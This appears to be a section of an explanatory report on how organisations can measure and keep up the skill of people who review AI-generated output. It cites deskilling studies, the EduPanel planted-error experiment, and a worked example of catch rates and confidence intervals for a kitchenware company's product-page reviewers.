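Much of the discussion of lost skill is based on opinion. A junior developer in *Verification-Conditioned Use* feared never being as good as "someone who grew up without artificial intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* asked lung specialists how great they thought the risk of losing skill was, but did not test their skills. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), engineers reported doing less stepping through code line by line and less learning of new programming languages when they worked with AI. They were describing a loss of practice, which may or may not lead to a loss of skill.

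The sound designers' worries about their own skills are of the same kind. Catalini and colleagues predict from a model that automation removes the junior work in which experts learn. These fears are reasonable grounds for testing reviewers, but they don't show how much skill anyone has lost.

### Ways to keep and build skill

The most obvious remedy is regular work without AI. Each of the kitchenware company's reviewers could write one product page a week from the manufacturer's data sheet, then compare it with a generated version. Nobody knows how much unaided work is enough. After they began using AI, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it. If their detection rate fell because they lost skill, doing nearly half of their examinations unaided did not prevent that loss.

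A new reviewer can also work beside an experienced one, with both checking the same page separately and writing down their verdicts. The experienced reviewer then explains what the new one missed and which line of the data sheet shows it. The case for this arrangement rests more on reasoning than on trials. It may matter more now because AI answers questions that juniors used to ask their seniors. In 12 of the 13 interviews in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, questions about how to write something or which software library to choose had disappeared. Those questions also let seniors see what a junior didn't know.

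Some evidence supports practice on known faults. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more silent faults after seeing how their earlier programs performed. The experiment had no comparison group without this feedback, so practice alone may explain part of the gain.

*AI Cosmos* (2026), a randomised study of 54 learners, supports hands-on practice more generally. Some learners had an ordinary AI assistant, some had an AI teacher, and some used a system that required them to write, run and repair code themselves. The last group made the largest gains on a test with two new problems a week later. The groups were small, and the test measured programming skill, not the ability to review someone else's code.

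Some junior developers set their own rules, such as not using any function until they understand the reason for it. The results for guided students and for programmers who asked about concepts suggest this is sensible. A firm could formally require juniors to explain generated code before submitting it.

### Why the usual figures mislead

Managers often judge a review by easily collected figures such as overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. If 3% of product pages have a fault, a reviewer who approves every page without reading it is right 97% of the time.

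An average can also hide a serious weakness. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 nurses rated how worried they were about patients in intensive care. They performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, but 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Morey and colleagues therefore recommend testing people and AI together, and separating the results for cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly.

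Reviewers' confidence and the number of checks they do are no better as measures. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study usually felt confident and did extra checks, yet missed most of the silent faults.

Even the number of faults a reviewer finds is of little use without the number missed. A reviewer who reports 12 faults in a month may have caught 12 out of 13 or 12 out of 60. An organisation can solve this problem with planted errors, which are faults deliberately added to the review stream, because it knows how many of them there were to find.

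### Experts checking an AI's ratings

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to test 12 people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its reasons, rated how much they agreed with it, and could change their own score.

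The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. After discarding cases that were unclear or required outside knowledge, they analysed 26 planted errors. They counted an error as caught when an expert rated their agreement with it at 1 or 2 out of 5.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

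Experts changed their own scores in only 21% of judgements where the AI's score was a planted error, and in 17% where it was correct. The 21% figure is less worrying than it sounds because the experts had scored the videos before seeing the AI's opinion. An expert who recognised a false AI score often had no reason to change their own. The same figure would be a serious problem if the AI's score took effect unless someone changed it. A test should therefore record both whether the reviewer identified the fault and whether they stopped the output.

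The 44% may be too high for ordinary work. The researchers had originally altered 34 of the 120 scores, or 28%, and faults are usually much rarer than that. They also left out errors that could be recognised only with outside knowledge, which the experts were bad at catching. One video wrongly placed DNA copying in the first stage of cell division. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video alone. But some of the scores were matters of opinion on which the experts often disagreed, and a wrong oven temperature should be easier to establish.

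### A test with 30 planted errors

The kitchenware company could test its three reviewers by planting one faulty page each working day for six weeks. Each planted page would replace one of the 12 daily second checks, so nobody's workload would grow. A planted error would count as caught only if the reviewer rejected the page and gave the right reason.

In an invented result, the reviewers catch 18 of the 30 planted errors, a catch rate of 60%. Another 30 would probably give a slightly different result, so the company needs a range as well as a single figure. One standard formula for a 95% interval is:

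**[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)**

Here k is the number of faults caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.96. With 18 of 30 caught, the interval is (19.92 ± 5.60) / 33.84, or about 42% to 75%. With 72 of 120 caught, the catch rate is still 60%, but the interval narrows to between 51% and 68%.

Whether 30 planted errors are enough depends on what the company needs to decide. If it requires a catch rate of at least 80% before relying on the reviewers alone, the reviewers have failed, because even the top of the interval is below 80%. If it requires only 50%, the test is inconclusive. Each reviewer saw only about ten planted errors, which is too few to rank the three.

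The company needs the false-alarm rate too. Suppose the reviewers reject 12 of 120 pages independently confirmed as sound. The rate is 10%, with an interval of about 6% to 17%. At 60 pages a day, the reviewers would make roughly six needless rejections, which would take an hour and a half to sort out at 15 minutes each. The company may accept this. If training later raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, the reviewers may only be rejecting more pages, without being any better at telling good from bad.

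Splitting the results by type of fault is often more useful than the total:

| Planted error | Caught | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A size or temperature that differs from the data sheet | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | Keep the present check |
| A claim the data sheet does not support | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% | Plant more before deciding |
| A missing safety warning | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% | Add another safeguard now |

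To help reviewers notice missing warnings, software could list every warning on the data sheet and make the reviewer find each one on the page. The company would then deliberately leave warnings out of more pages to test whether this had worked.

The overall catch rate of 60% applies only to an equal mix of the three types. If 70% of the real faults are wrong figures, 20% are unsupported claims and 10% are missing warnings, the same reviewers would catch about 79%. If the shares of wrong figures and missing warnings are swapped, they would catch about 37%. The company should use its records of past faults to estimate the real mix.

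### Objections to planting errors

Planted errors may be unlike real ones. A casserole dish 400 metres wide, for example, is easy to catch, and the EduPanel results show how much an error's size can matter. It is better to reuse real faults that earlier reviews missed, or to make small changes of the same kind. A second expert should confirm that each one is a fault and that the reviewer has the evidence to find it. Dong and colleagues discarded eight of their 34 altered scores at this stage. Pages with planted faults also need to be about as rare as real faulty pages, because reviewers who see faults constantly will look harder than usual.

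Staff may feel tricked when their employer plants errors for them to find. The company can tell them in advance that it does this, without saying when, and show them each planted error soon after their verdict. Reviewers may be more careful once they know, so the results may not reflect how they worked before the programme began. That matters little if the planting continues. If managers punish people for single misses, reviewers have a reason to warn each other about planted pages or to reject anything doubtful. It is fairer to use the results first to improve instructions, evidence and training.

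The most serious objection to planting errors is that one could escape into use. A false oven temperature on a live product page could hurt a customer. The company should plant errors only in copies, keep a list of them outside the review system, and have software block the copies from publication whatever the reviewer decides. It should test the block on a harmless page before planting anything dangerous. One named person should confirm each day that every planted page is gone. For medicine doses or court papers, it is safer to run the test on old cases in a separate system, even though reviewers may then realise they are being tested.

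### What questionnaires can add

Questionnaires on "AI literacy", meaning knowledge of AI and skill in using it, are much cheaper than tests with planted errors, but many ask people to rate themselves. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of such measures, found that self-ratings were almost unrelated to scores on knowledge tests. The combined correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and its uncertainty interval included zero. This estimate came from only three studies, all from one research programme, so the true figure is uncertain, but it gives employers no reason to accept self-ratings as proof of ability.

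Verí describes a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI, with right and wrong answers, that predicted students' performance on AI-supported tasks better than their self-ratings did. Such a test could identify people who need basic training, but it could not measure the subject knowledge needed to review a particular output, such as which safety warnings belong on a casserole dish.

Asking people about their habits may be more useful than asking about their ability. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item questionnaire on whether people verify AI output, try to understand how AI works and think about the consequences of relying on it, and tested it across six studies with 1,341 participants. People with higher scores checked more often and in more ways, and judged claims more accurately in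 a fact-checking task with a chatbot.

A realistic job task comes closer to measuring what an employer needs to know. Verí cites an assessment in US Navy robotics training in which a job scenario was a better measure of applied skill than general tests. He found no questionnaire or test with a validated pass mark for the workplace. The kitchenware company could use a questionnaire to decide what to teach its reviewers, but it would still need the planted errors to find out whether those reviewers notice a missing warning.
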